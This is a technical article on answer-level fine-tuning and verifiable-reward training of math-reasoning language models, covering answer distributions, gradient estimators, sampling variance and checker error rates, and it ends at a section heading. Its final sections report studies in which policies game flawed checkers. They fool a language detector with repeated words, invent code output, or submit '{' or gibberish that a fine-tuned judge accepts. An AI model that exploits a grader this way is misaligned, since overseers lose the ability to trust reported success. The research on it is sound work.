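# Answer-level fine-tuning of language models: training on final answers without supervising the reasoning

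## Questions, reasoning traces and final answers

Answer-level fine-tuning is a family of methods for training a language model on its final answers without supervising how it reaches them. Given a mathematics problem, a model usually writes out some working and then states a result. The training compares the result with a known correct answer, or measures some other property of the results, and adjusts the model accordingly. The name comes from *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026), but the practice is several years older.

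### From a question to an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to texts. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. Write x for the question and y for the text that the model produces in response, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. Then

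π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

A program generates a response by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so asking the same question twice can produce two different responses. π is usually called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to improve behaviour.

The probabilities depend on a very large set of numerical parameters. Developers first set these parameters by training the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them for a narrower purpose. The model before fine-tuning is the starting model, π₀.

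The reasoning trace, y, is the text between the question and the final answer. Strictly, y must also contain the closing line that states the answer, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counts that line as part of the trace. An extraction function E then reads the final answer z from y, so that E(y) = z. E can be a few lines of code. Commonly, the model puts its result in a box using a typesetting command, and a simple pattern search finds the contents whatever the working looks like. Lambert lists alternatives, such as the phrase "The answer is" or a pair of special tags. Finally, z is compared with the reference answer, the correct result stored with the question.

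E maps many traces to one answer, since two samples from one model can reach the same number by different routes. E also has to treat different spellings of an answer as the same answer. If it treats "12" and "12.0" as different, it splits one answer's probability between two entries. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) raises this problem for methods that vote among answer strings.

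The running example is the question "What is 15% of 80?", whose reference answer is 12. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model can write only five traces.

| Trace | Working | Final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 12 | 0.10 |
| B | 10% of 80 is 8, 5% is 4, and 8 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 0.05 |
| C | 15% is 1.5, and 1.5 × 80 = 12 | 12 | 0.05 |
| D | 15% is 1.5, and 1.5 × 80 = 120 | 120 | 0.50 |
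| E | 10% of 80 is 8 | 8 | 0.30 |

In the table, E is a trace label, not the extraction function E(y). Traces A and B are sound. Trace C contains two factor-of-ten mistakes that cancel. Trace D makes the first of C's mistakes and then multiplies correctly. Trace E stops before adding the remaining 5%.

### Worked solutions, step grades and reference answers

One could improve this model by training it on any of three kinds of data, which differ in how much of the trace a person has to write or read.

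One is a worked solution for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token of the given text. If the stored solution is trace B, the training raises the probability of B and does not reward trace A, even though A is equally right. Good worked solutions are also slow to write, and *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, 2023) gives the expense of producing them by hand as the reason for seeking an alternative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on a model it trained to reason, adds that a model that copies human solutions cannot be expected to do better than they do, and may never try approaches that people would not take. This was DeepSeek-AI's hypothesis when it designed the training, and the objection is weaker where the human solutions are excellent and the model's own attempts are poor.

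Another kind of data is grades for the individual steps of traces that the model itself has written. Training on these grades is called process supervision. Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, showed annotators a problem, its reference solution and a model's attempt, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. The researchers treated that step and all later ones as incorrect, and the earlier ones as correct. After removing about 20% of the data for poor agreement or ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts at 530 problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected step labels on a far larger scale at OpenAI, where annotators labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their training set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used the labels to train a separate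 model that scores solutions, and did not train the model that wrote the solutions on them.

The remaining kind is the reference answer alone, which gives outcome supervision. A program extracts the model's final answer, compares it with the reference and marks it right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues needed no human labour to produce these grades, because a program could check the answer to every problem in their collection.

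Traces C and D show how process and outcome supervision differ. An annotator who grades steps would mark the same error in both, the claim that 15% is 1.5, and give both the same labels from there on. A program that grades answers gives C full marks, the same as A, and gives D none. Process supervision therefore provides more information about a failed attempt, because it locates the error, and it also catches errors that don't affect the answer. Outcome supervision relies on correct answers mostly coming from correct working. A later section covers the evidence on how often they do.

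### Why mathematics has so many reference answers

School exercises, examinations and competitions come with answers because people need them for marking. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced 1.45 million training questions back to their origins and attributed more than 99.7% of them to just 20 sources. The largest is a set of about 342,000 Chinese school problems. Olympiad collections supply another 297,000, and an online forum for competition mathematics supplies about 107,000. Nearly a third of the total comes from sources that Huang and colleagues class as synthetic, meaning that software generated the problems. Most of the published datasets repackage the same upstream material, so the questions are less varied than one would expect from the total. Huang and colleagues also found 36,148 leaked items, which overlap with the tests that researchers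 use to measure progress.

Such material needs some cleaning before it can be used for training, though this takes much less work than grading steps. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, began with about 643,000 problems. One of their main sources stored full solutions with no separate answer field, so they searched each solution for a boxed expression and discarded the problem unless they found exactly one. They then kept only questions with a single correct answer that a program can verify, that is hard to guess, and that fits in a number or formula. They removed multiple-choice questions because a model that picks at random is right 25% to 50% of the time, but they rewrote 47,000 of them as open questions. They also removed requests for a proof, since a proof has no short result to compare. About 251,000 problems remained, compared with 8,000 in GSM8K and 12,000 in MATH,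 the two collections that most earlier work had used. These problems are plentiful, but they cover only the part of mathematics that ends in a short answer.

Reference answers can also be reused, which matters more as training grows. A step grade applies only to one trace, but the same reference answer can be used to grade any number of traces, including those the model has not yet generated. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 traces for each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 training steps. That comes to about 5.3 million graded traces, roughly seventy times the number of solutions that Lightman and colleagues' annotators labelled.

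### The answer distribution and the quantities built on it

Outcome supervision depends on what the model answers, and a single answer can collect probability from many traces. The answer distribution ν adds it up:

ν(z|x) = Σ π(y|x), summed over all traces y with E(y) = z.

In the example, ν(12|x) = 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.20, while ν(120|x) = 0.50 and ν(8|x) = 0.30. The success rate p is the probability that one sampled trace ends in a correct answer, so here p = 0.20. The model's most probable answer, 120, is wrong. The sum is easy to compute with five traces, but a real model can produce too many to list, and most of the methods in this field exist because of that difficulty.

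A model that is usually wrong may still be right occasionally, and pass@k measures this. It is the probability that at least one of k sampled traces ends in a correct answer. For a single question and independent samples,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.20, pass@1 is 0.20, pass@4 is about 0.59 and pass@16 is about 0.97. On a test with many questions, researchers average pass@k over the questions, and models with the same average success rate can have different results. For example, on a two-question test, a model that always solves one question and never solves the other has an average success rate of 0.5 and a pass@4 of 0.5. A model that solves each question half the time has the same average success rate, but its pass@4 is about 0.94. Huang and colleagues therefore report both measures. They interpret a gain in average success as more efficient sampling and a gain in pass@k as a wider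 range of solvable problems.

One more quantity measures how far training has moved the policy. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of π from the starting model π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over all traces y.

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order matters: KL(π₀‖π) is in general a different number.

With these pieces it is possible to say exactly what an answer-level objective is. In the formulation of Mohri and colleagues, training looks for the policy that minimises the average over questions of

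R(ν(·|x)) + β KL(π‖π₀).

The task term R can depend on the policy only through its answer distribution. Setting R = −p trains for correctness. Other choices of R reward either agreement among the answers or a wide spread of them, and need no reference answer. The number β sets how strongly the KL term holds the policy near the starting model. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning models were trained without this term, which is equivalent to setting β to zero.

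R depends only on the distribution of final answers, while the KL term also depends on how probability is divided among traces that reach the same answer. Suppose training doubles the success rate to 0.40, and the probabilities of D and E shrink proportionally, to 0.375 and 0.225. One policy doubles A, B and C to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. Another gives the whole 0.40 to A and nothing to B or C. Their answer distributions are identical, so they have the same value of R, whatever function R is. Their KL divergences from the starting model differ, at about 0.10 for the first and 0.38 for the second. With β above zero, the objective therefore favours the first policy, which keeps the unsound trace C. With β at zero, the objective is equal for both, and the details of the training procedure must determine which one results.

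### A new name for an older practice

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used what they called "Final-answer RL", following the Self-Taught Reasoner method of Zelikman and colleagues. That method samples reasoning traces, keeps those that end in the right answer, and fine-tunes the model on them. Phan's 2023 method aims to directly maximize the probability of the correct answer, averaged approximately over all the reasoning that could lead to it.

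The most widely used term, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented language model that Lambert worked on. RLVR takes the existing recipe for training on human preferences and replaces the learned model of those preferences with a function that checks the output. The report acknowledges that others had already done this for mathematics alone. According to Lambert, the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but changed the name because some tasks have no single true answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests. *DeepSeek-R1* then applied the approach at much larger scale. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reward for mathematics depended on the final answer and on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags, not on what the reasoning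 contained. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because the earlier model tended to mix languages.

"Answer-level fine-tuning" and RLVR overlap but are not the same. RLVR includes checks on whole outputs, such as whether a text obeys a formatting instruction, which involve more than comparing a short answer with a stored one. Answer-level fine-tuning includes goals such as agreement or variety among answers, where there is nothing to verify. The term "answer-level fine-tuning" is newer and is still used mostly by the people who coined it. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) use it in a follow-up paper, *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, and contrast it with trace-level fine-tuning, which optimises particular intermediate steps.

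## Why the probability of an answer cannot be computed exactly

For a real model, the sum that defines ν(z|x) is out of reach, but this obstructs some training objectives much more than others.

### The size of the sum

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes traces of 1,000 tokens. There are then 100,000^1000 = 10^5000 possible traces. A computer that scored 10^18 traces a second would score about 3 × 10^34 of them in a billion years.

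Most of these strings are gibberish with negligible probability, but there are still too many sensible ones to sum over. A solution with two equally natural wordings at each of 100 places has 2^100 versions, or about 10^30, each with about 10^−30 of the solution's total probability.

Nobody has a list of the traces that end in a given answer, either. Mohri and colleagues describe this set as unknown and vast. Even when a set is easy to describe, its total probability can be hard to compute. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of texts of length T that end in the word "love". Computing their total probability means summing over roughly |V|^T sequences, where |V| is the vocabulary size.

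If the next token depended only on the previous one, a program could compute the probability exactly by moving along the text position by position and keeping one running total for each possible last token. With the sizes above, that would take about 10^13 multiplications, which is feasible. In a language model, the next token can depend on everything before it, so the program generally can't combine two different beginnings into one total.

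Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing the total probability of all texts that end at exactly a given length is #P-hard, even for models whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute. This means the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast general method, so a general shortcut is unlikely to exist.

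The proof builds a model around a formula with m true-or-false variables. The model writes m random bits, one for each variable. If these values satisfy the formula, it ends the text immediately, and otherwise it adds another symbol first. The probability of a text that ends at position m + 1 is therefore the number of solutions divided by 2^m, so computing it exactly would also give the number of solutions. This is a worst-case result about models built for the proof, and a particular trained model might have some regularity that makes its sums easier to compute.

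Drawing a text from the same model takes at most m + 2 steps. If half of the possible assignments satisfy the formula, a few hundred samples give a decent estimate of the probability, but if only one in 2^100 does, sampling will almost certainly never find it.

### Why backpropagation stops at the answer

Supervised fine-tuning computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through every operation between the model's parameters and the quantity to be improved. Each operation has to be differentiable, meaning that its output changes at a definite rate as its input changes. The operations that compute the log-probability of a stored solution are all differentiable.

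The mark on a sampled answer does not change smoothly with the model's parameters, because two steps between them involve discrete symbols: a program draws tokens at random, and the extraction function searches the finished text for a result. Suppose the model has written trace D. A tiny change in the parameters does not change that text, its answer of 120 or its mark of 0. The derivative of the mark is therefore zero, which gives no indication of how to change the parameters to reach 12.

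The success rate p, by contrast, changes smoothly with the parameters because it is a sum of probabilities that do. The only obstacle is that backpropagation cannot compute its gradient through the text of one sample. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that researchers use reinforcement learning for such tasks to get around this obstacle, not because average reward is the better objective.

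### Two formulas for the gradient

Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter. Let r(y) be 1 if trace y ends in a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ π(y|x) r(y), summed over all traces y.

The mark r(y) of a fixed trace does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient acts only on π:

∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y|x).

By the chain rule, ∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x), so ∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x). Substituting this gives

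∇p = Σ π(y|x) r(y) ∇log π(y|x).

A sum weighted by π(y|x) is an average over traces drawn from the policy, so the gradient of p is the average of r(y) ∇log π(y|x) over such traces. Statisticians call ∇log π(y|x) the score of y. Backpropagation can compute it for any trace, because it is the sum of the gradients of the trace's token log-probabilities.

The formula for log p takes one more step. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p,

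∇log p = Σ [π(y|x) r(y) / p] ∇log π(y|x).

The weights in square brackets are the probabilities of the traces given that the answer is correct, so they are zero for wrong traces and add up to one over the correct ones. The gradient of log p is therefore the average score over correct traces only. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves this formula, and *RL2ML* (2026) builds on it. Later sections describe the training methods that use it.

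To apply both formulas to "What is 15% of 80?", we need a model with parameters. We give each of the five traces one adjustable number, its logit, and compute the trace's probability by exponentiating its logit and dividing by the sum of all five exponentials. The score of a trace with respect to its own logit is then 1 minus its probability. With respect to any other trace's logit, the score is the negative of that other trace's probability.

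| Logit | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Gradient of p | Gradient of log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| D | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| E | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.30 |

The gradient of p weights the three score columns by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the probabilities of A, B and C. Traces D and E have r = 0 and contribute nothing, but their logits still fall because the five probabilities must add up to one. The gradient of log p uses the weights 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, which are the shares of A, B and C among correct traces. Each of its entries is five times larger than in the gradient of p, since 1/p = 5. Both gradients raise the logit of C as much as that of B, even though C contains two mistakes that cancel.

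### Which objectives need the missing sum

Computing p exactly is impossible in practice, but training a model to increase p doesn't require it. A program can estimate ∇p without carrying out the sum by sampling N traces from the model, grading each one, and averaging r(y) ∇log π(y|x). Each term has expected value ∇p, so the estimate is unbiased even with a single trace. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, from 1992.

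Mohri and colleagues treat these two points as one in their introduction, where they write that computing the gradient of an answer's probability requires summing over all the traces that lead to it. Their framework does cover the exception. They note that when the objective is the average of a fixed reward, it is a linear function of the answer distribution, and the problem reduces to standard reinforcement learning.

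Linearity matters because the gradient of a nonlinear task term R(ν) has weights that depend on the answer probabilities. Repeating the derivation above for every answer shows that ∇R is the average over sampled traces of w(z) ∇log π(y|x), where z is the trace's answer and w(z) is the derivative of R with respect to ν(z|x). For p, w(z) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which a checker can supply. For log p, the weight of a correct answer is 1/p. For entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, w(z) is −log ν(z|x) − 1. These last two weights require probabilities that nobody can compute exactly. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) draws a similar contrast between reinforcement learning, whose objective is linear in the policy, and supervised fine-tuning, whose gradient passes through a logarithm.

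Estimating the probabilities from samples and putting the estimates into the formula introduces a bias when the formula takes a logarithm. Suppose an estimate of p = 0.20 comes out as 0.10 half the time and 0.30 the other half. The estimate is right on average, but the average of its logarithm is −1.75, while log 0.20 is −1.61. This follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. If all the samples fail, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

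When N is large enough for such failures to be negligible, the bias in the estimate of log p is about −(1 − p) / (2Np). Averaging over more groups of the same size reduces random error but doesn't remove this bias, because it is the same for every group. A later section covers the effect on methods that use logarithmic rewards with small groups.

Some non-linear objectives can be estimated without bias. One is the probability that two independent traces give the same answer, which is 0.20² + 0.50² + 0.30² = 0.38 in the example. The fraction of independently sampled pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of it. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* uses the same idea to write the K-th power of an answer's probability as an average over K independently sampled traces. In general, the expected value of anything computed from the number of successes in N samples is a polynomial in p of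 degree at most N. The logarithm is not a polynomial, so no formula applied to the number of successes can estimate log p without bias.

Estimating the gradient of log p is less of a problem than estimating log p itself. Averaging the scores of the correct traces in a group gives the right expected value whenever there is at least one correct trace. The bias comes entirely from groups with no correct traces, where the estimate is set to zero. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that the expected estimate is ∇log p multiplied by pass@N, so for a single question the gradient is shorter but its direction is unchanged.

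### How many samples a hard question needs

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. If each sample is correct with probability p, the fraction of correct answers among N samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, √((1 − p)/(Np)). The chance that all N samples fail is (1 − p)^N.

| Success rate p | Relative error, N = 16 | No success, N = 16 | Relative error, N = 64 | No success, N = 64 |
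|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.002% | 12.5% | practically 0% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 3% | 25% | practically 0% |
| 0.01 | 249% | 85% | 124% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 790% | 98% | 395% | 94% |

Suppose a model has a probability p = 0.01 of reaching the correct answer to a question, and we estimate p as the fraction of correct traces in a group of N = 16 samples. The estimate is zero in 85% of groups and at least 1/16, more than six times the true value, in the rest. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take 9,900 samples for this one question. A 95% chance of seeing at least one correct trace takes 299.

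Groups in which every trace succeeds can also be uninformative. Many methods compare each trace's reward with the average of its group, so a group with identical rewards produces no update. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G traces contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a trace succeeds. This probability is highest at p = 0.5 and close to Gp when p is very small. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, show that the group size needed to keep the rate of uninformative groups below a fixed level grows in proportion to 1/p as questions get harder. They train agents on tasks with many steps and give partial credit for completed subtasks, so that failed attempts can receive different rewards. This goes beyond outcome supervision because it needs checks on intermediate results.

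### Whether the noise is prohibitive

Mohri and colleagues call standard estimators such as REINFORCE "prohibitively high-variance" for answer-level training, because these estimators must assign credit to the particular trace that produced a good answer without information about whether other traces would have done better. They add that such estimators often need sophisticated variance reduction or very large samples.

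A simple way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline b, a number that does not depend on the sampled trace, from each reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the average score over all traces is zero. The probabilities of all traces always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls high variance a significant drawback of REINFORCE and recommends the question's expected reward, here p, as the baseline.

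In the running example, a 16-trace estimate of ∇p has a typical error of 77% of the gradient's length. Subtracting p = 0.20 as a baseline reduces this to 63%. A baseline of 0.37 would reduce it to 59%, so p is a good choice but not quite the best. Since p is unknown in practice, methods have to estimate it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* tests a related correction for its own estimator, subtracting the average score of all sampled traces. With 4 to 128 traces per question, this consistently lowered the variance, and the effect was largest with few traces.

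Mohri and colleagues' direct evidence on variance comes from a synthetic test with 10,000 traces and 10 answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, but on "easy" instances every trace also receives 8 points regardless of its answer. REINFORCE, with one moving-average baseline for all instances, levels off at about 80% accuracy. Their method compares traces within a group and reaches 100%.

Most of the noise in this test comes from the 8 extra points, which a separate baseline for each instance removes. Correctness rewards of 0 and 1 have no such offset, although success rates differ between questions. The test therefore shows the weakness of a shared baseline, not a failure of sampling. Mohri and colleagues themselves use a sampled policy gradient in their language-model experiments, with 24 to 32 traces per prompt.

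*Back to Basics* (2024) argues, by contrast, that the variance of REINFORCE is not a practical concern in fine-tuning, because a pre-trained model is such a strong starting point. In its comparison of estimators that trade bias against variance, the one with no bias and the most variance did best. But those experiments trained models on human preferences, where a response usually earns some graded reward. They provide little evidence about a mathematics question that the model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts.

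Training also spreads the noise over many questions. One experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used 256 questions per step with 16 traces each, or 4,096 traces in total. If every question had a success rate of 0.01, a step would contain about 41 correct traces from about 38 questions. The errors partly cancel in the combined update, and improvements on those 38 questions may carry over to the others.

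Low success rates cause a separate difficulty that is easy to mistake for noise. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* includes a test that trains an image classifier from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The classifier writes no reasoning, so the researchers could compute the probability of the correct label exactly and compare training methods against it. This probability started at about 0.001. Training on the exact log-probability made steady progress, but with REINFORCE the success rate was still below 0.003 after 1,500 steps.

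The researchers then measured the gradients using 131,072 samples per image, enough to estimate a success rate of 0.001 to within about 9%. The REINFORCE gradients were still tiny, which noise can't explain. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the exact gradient of p is a thousand times smaller than that of log p when p = 0.001. The researchers caution that the complete stall may be due to training from scratch. On a pre-trained language model, REINFORCE produced usable gradients, though they were still weak on hard questions.

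"Prohibitive" is therefore too strong a description of training for correctness in general. At success rates of 0.2 or more, 16 traces per question and a simple baseline give a usable signal. At a success rate of 0.01, the word does fit a single question with 16 traces, mainly because most groups of that size contain no correct trace to learn from. A better baseline can't help with those groups.

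## Where the correctness signal comes from and how it errs

The mark r(y) in both gradient formulas comes from a checker, and checkers make mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes and concluded that their frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

### How a checker turns a trace into a 0 or a 1

A rule-based checker is a program that extracts the final answer from the trace, normalises the text (for example, by removing spaces and dollar signs), and tests whether the result is mathematically equal to the reference answer. It returns 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails.

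The equality test often has several stages. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a checker that first compares the two answers as strings. If they differ, it reads both as numbers and accepts a relative difference of up to 10^−4. If that fails too, it passes both expressions to a computer algebra program. For a reference answer of 12, the string comparison accepts "12", the numerical comparison accepts "12.0", and the algebra program can accept "√144".

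Each step can go wrong on a correct answer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, give many examples, including these:

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8° | 18.8 | Missing unit |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval or inequality |
| 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 | Exponent or root |
| 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 | Named variables |
| 600/7 | 85.71 | Exact or rounded |

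The last pair is debatable, since 85.71 only approximates 600/7. Xu and colleagues count it as correct, so they measure error rates against a fairly lenient standard.

Most of the rejections in Xin's audit had more trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or a line break, and gave the results to four checkers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two of the checkers were configurations of the same software library, Math-Verify, yet they disagreed on about half of the rewrites. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the library's default configuration. A small setting in the checker can therefore change both a model's rewards and its reported test score. However, these figures are not error rates for training, because a real model does not produce the rewrites in the same proportions.

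False acceptances are rarer with rule-based checkers, but they do occur. The staged checker accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000, because the relative difference is exactly 10^−4. Xin found that it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was above that. With a looser tolerance, off-by-one errors pass at smaller reference values. The physics checker in *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) accepts numbers within 1% of the reference. That tolerance is reasonable for a measured quantity, but it would also allow 201 for a counting problem whose answer is 200.

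Yang's checker also accepts a matching letter on multiple-choice questions, so a lucky guess earns a reward even though the checker has compared the letters correctly. Albalak and colleagues removed or rewrote such questions for this reason. Rewarding a lucky guess is a false acceptance only if the reward is meant to identify solved problems. The same is true of rewarding trace C, which reaches the correct answer because its two errors cancel.

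### Measured error rates

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to questions from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o to label each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. The problem grows as models improve, because stronger models solve questions whose answers are more complicated to write down.

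Xu and colleagues report that 38.5% of the 226,000 responses a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. Xu and colleagues had sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, so their checker accepted at most about 780,000. It therefore rejected 10% or more of the correct answers, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' estimate.

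False rejections can make it look as if a model cannot solve a hard question. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on difficult questions, the rule-based checker at one early stage rejected every trace in the group for 50% of them. When language models rechecked the same traces, the figure fell to 35%. So 15% of the questions had at least one correct trace to learn from, but the checker had given all of their traces a zero.

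The usual remedy is a model-based checker, a language model that reads the answer and the reference and judges whether they match. It can recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same length of time. It also tends to accept more wrong answers, though Gupta and Joshi found an exception. These are three of the results they collected, the first two on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems:

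| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a scoring model, on artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

A compromise is to run the rules first and use the model to check only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues did this with a small general-purpose language model, and the trained policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% for training with the rules alone. Xu and colleagues built a dedicated checker for the same role, which improved scores by 2 to 3 points on average.

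### Errors that do not depend on the trace

Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer, and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. Suppose that both are constant, so that nothing in the trace affects the chance of a mistake except whether its answer is correct. A trace can earn a reward by being correct and accepted, with probability p(1 − b), or by being wrong and accepted, with probability (1 − p)a. The expected reward is therefore

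p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

The first term is constant, so the gradient of the expected reward is (1 − a − b)∇p. When a + b is below 1, this gradient points in the same direction as ∇p but is shorter. It is zero when a + b equals 1 and points in the opposite direction when a + b is above 1.

For the three checkers in the table, the factor 1 − a − b is about 0.90, 0.50 and 0.59. At 0.50, the expected update is half as long as it would be with an error-free checker. If the sampling noise stays about the same, estimating the update's direction equally well takes roughly four times as many traces.

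*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same factor in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method described in the next section. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The average gap between correct and wrong traces then becomes (1 − a − b)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. In the paper's idealised model, any positive factor eventually brings the success rate to 1, and noise only affects how long this takes. In an experiment, a model trained to write Python programs with randomly corrupted rewards improved when the factor was positive and got worse when it was negative.

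However, real training runs stop long before "eventually". Gupta and Joshi report that with a factor of 0.3, the programming model scored 14.6 to 16.0 at the end of training, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. Milder noise did little harm in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), another study of programming. For every combination of error rates from 5% to 30%, the best score during training was between 0.87 and 0.91. The researchers ran most combinations only once, and a best score doesn't show whether performance declined later.

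A harsher test reverses all the rewards for some questions, which trains the model towards wrong answers on them. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey did this to 40% of the questions, which leaves an average factor of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions were reversed, although the average factor was 0.4 and the formula therefore predicts only slower learning. The factor's sign is a useful guide to the expected update, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular run will be stable.

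### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula fails when mistakes depend on features of the trace. Suppose a checker for "What is 15% of 80?" only searches the answer for the characters "12", so it accepts both 12 and 120. Trace D accounts for 0.50 of the 0.80 probability of wrong answers, so a = 0.625 and b = 0. The factor is 0.375, which would predict slow progress towards a success rate of 1.

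With one logit per trace, as in the previous section, the actual gradient of the expected reward is 0.15 for D's logit and only 0.03 for A's. Each exact gradient step therefore increases D's lead over the three correct traces and lowers E's probability. The expected reward approaches 1, but the success rate can never exceed 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on long decimal sums and built specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker. Without those errors, success rates rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9. Random errors mostly delayed this improvement. So did false rejections tied to a particular format, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker rejected every correct response written in English, one model switched to Chinese. The other kept using English but inserted repeated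 words that made the language detector misclassify its responses.

Systematic false acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer, and progress stopped early. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", one of the models levelled off at a success rate of 64%, compared with 86% after clean training. With the word "python" instead, the rate fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding "Certainly" only added a polite opening to otherwise sound working, while rewarding "python" led the model to write code and invent its output.

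The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted only those on one side of the correct value. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse.

These triggers were artificial, but Huang and colleagues saw a policy find one on its own. They fine-tuned a small language model to judge answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of examples, and used its judgments as part of the reward in training. This worked until about step 450, after which the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, and the fine-tuned judge accepted both.

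The untuned version of the same checker caused no such trouble in training, although a direct test showed that these tricks could fool it too. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the tricks. A checker that gave its verdict without writing out reasoning first resisted nearly all of them, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. High accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore poor evidence that a checker will stay accurate during training, because the policy soon produces answers unlike those in the set.

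### Using the majority answer as the reference

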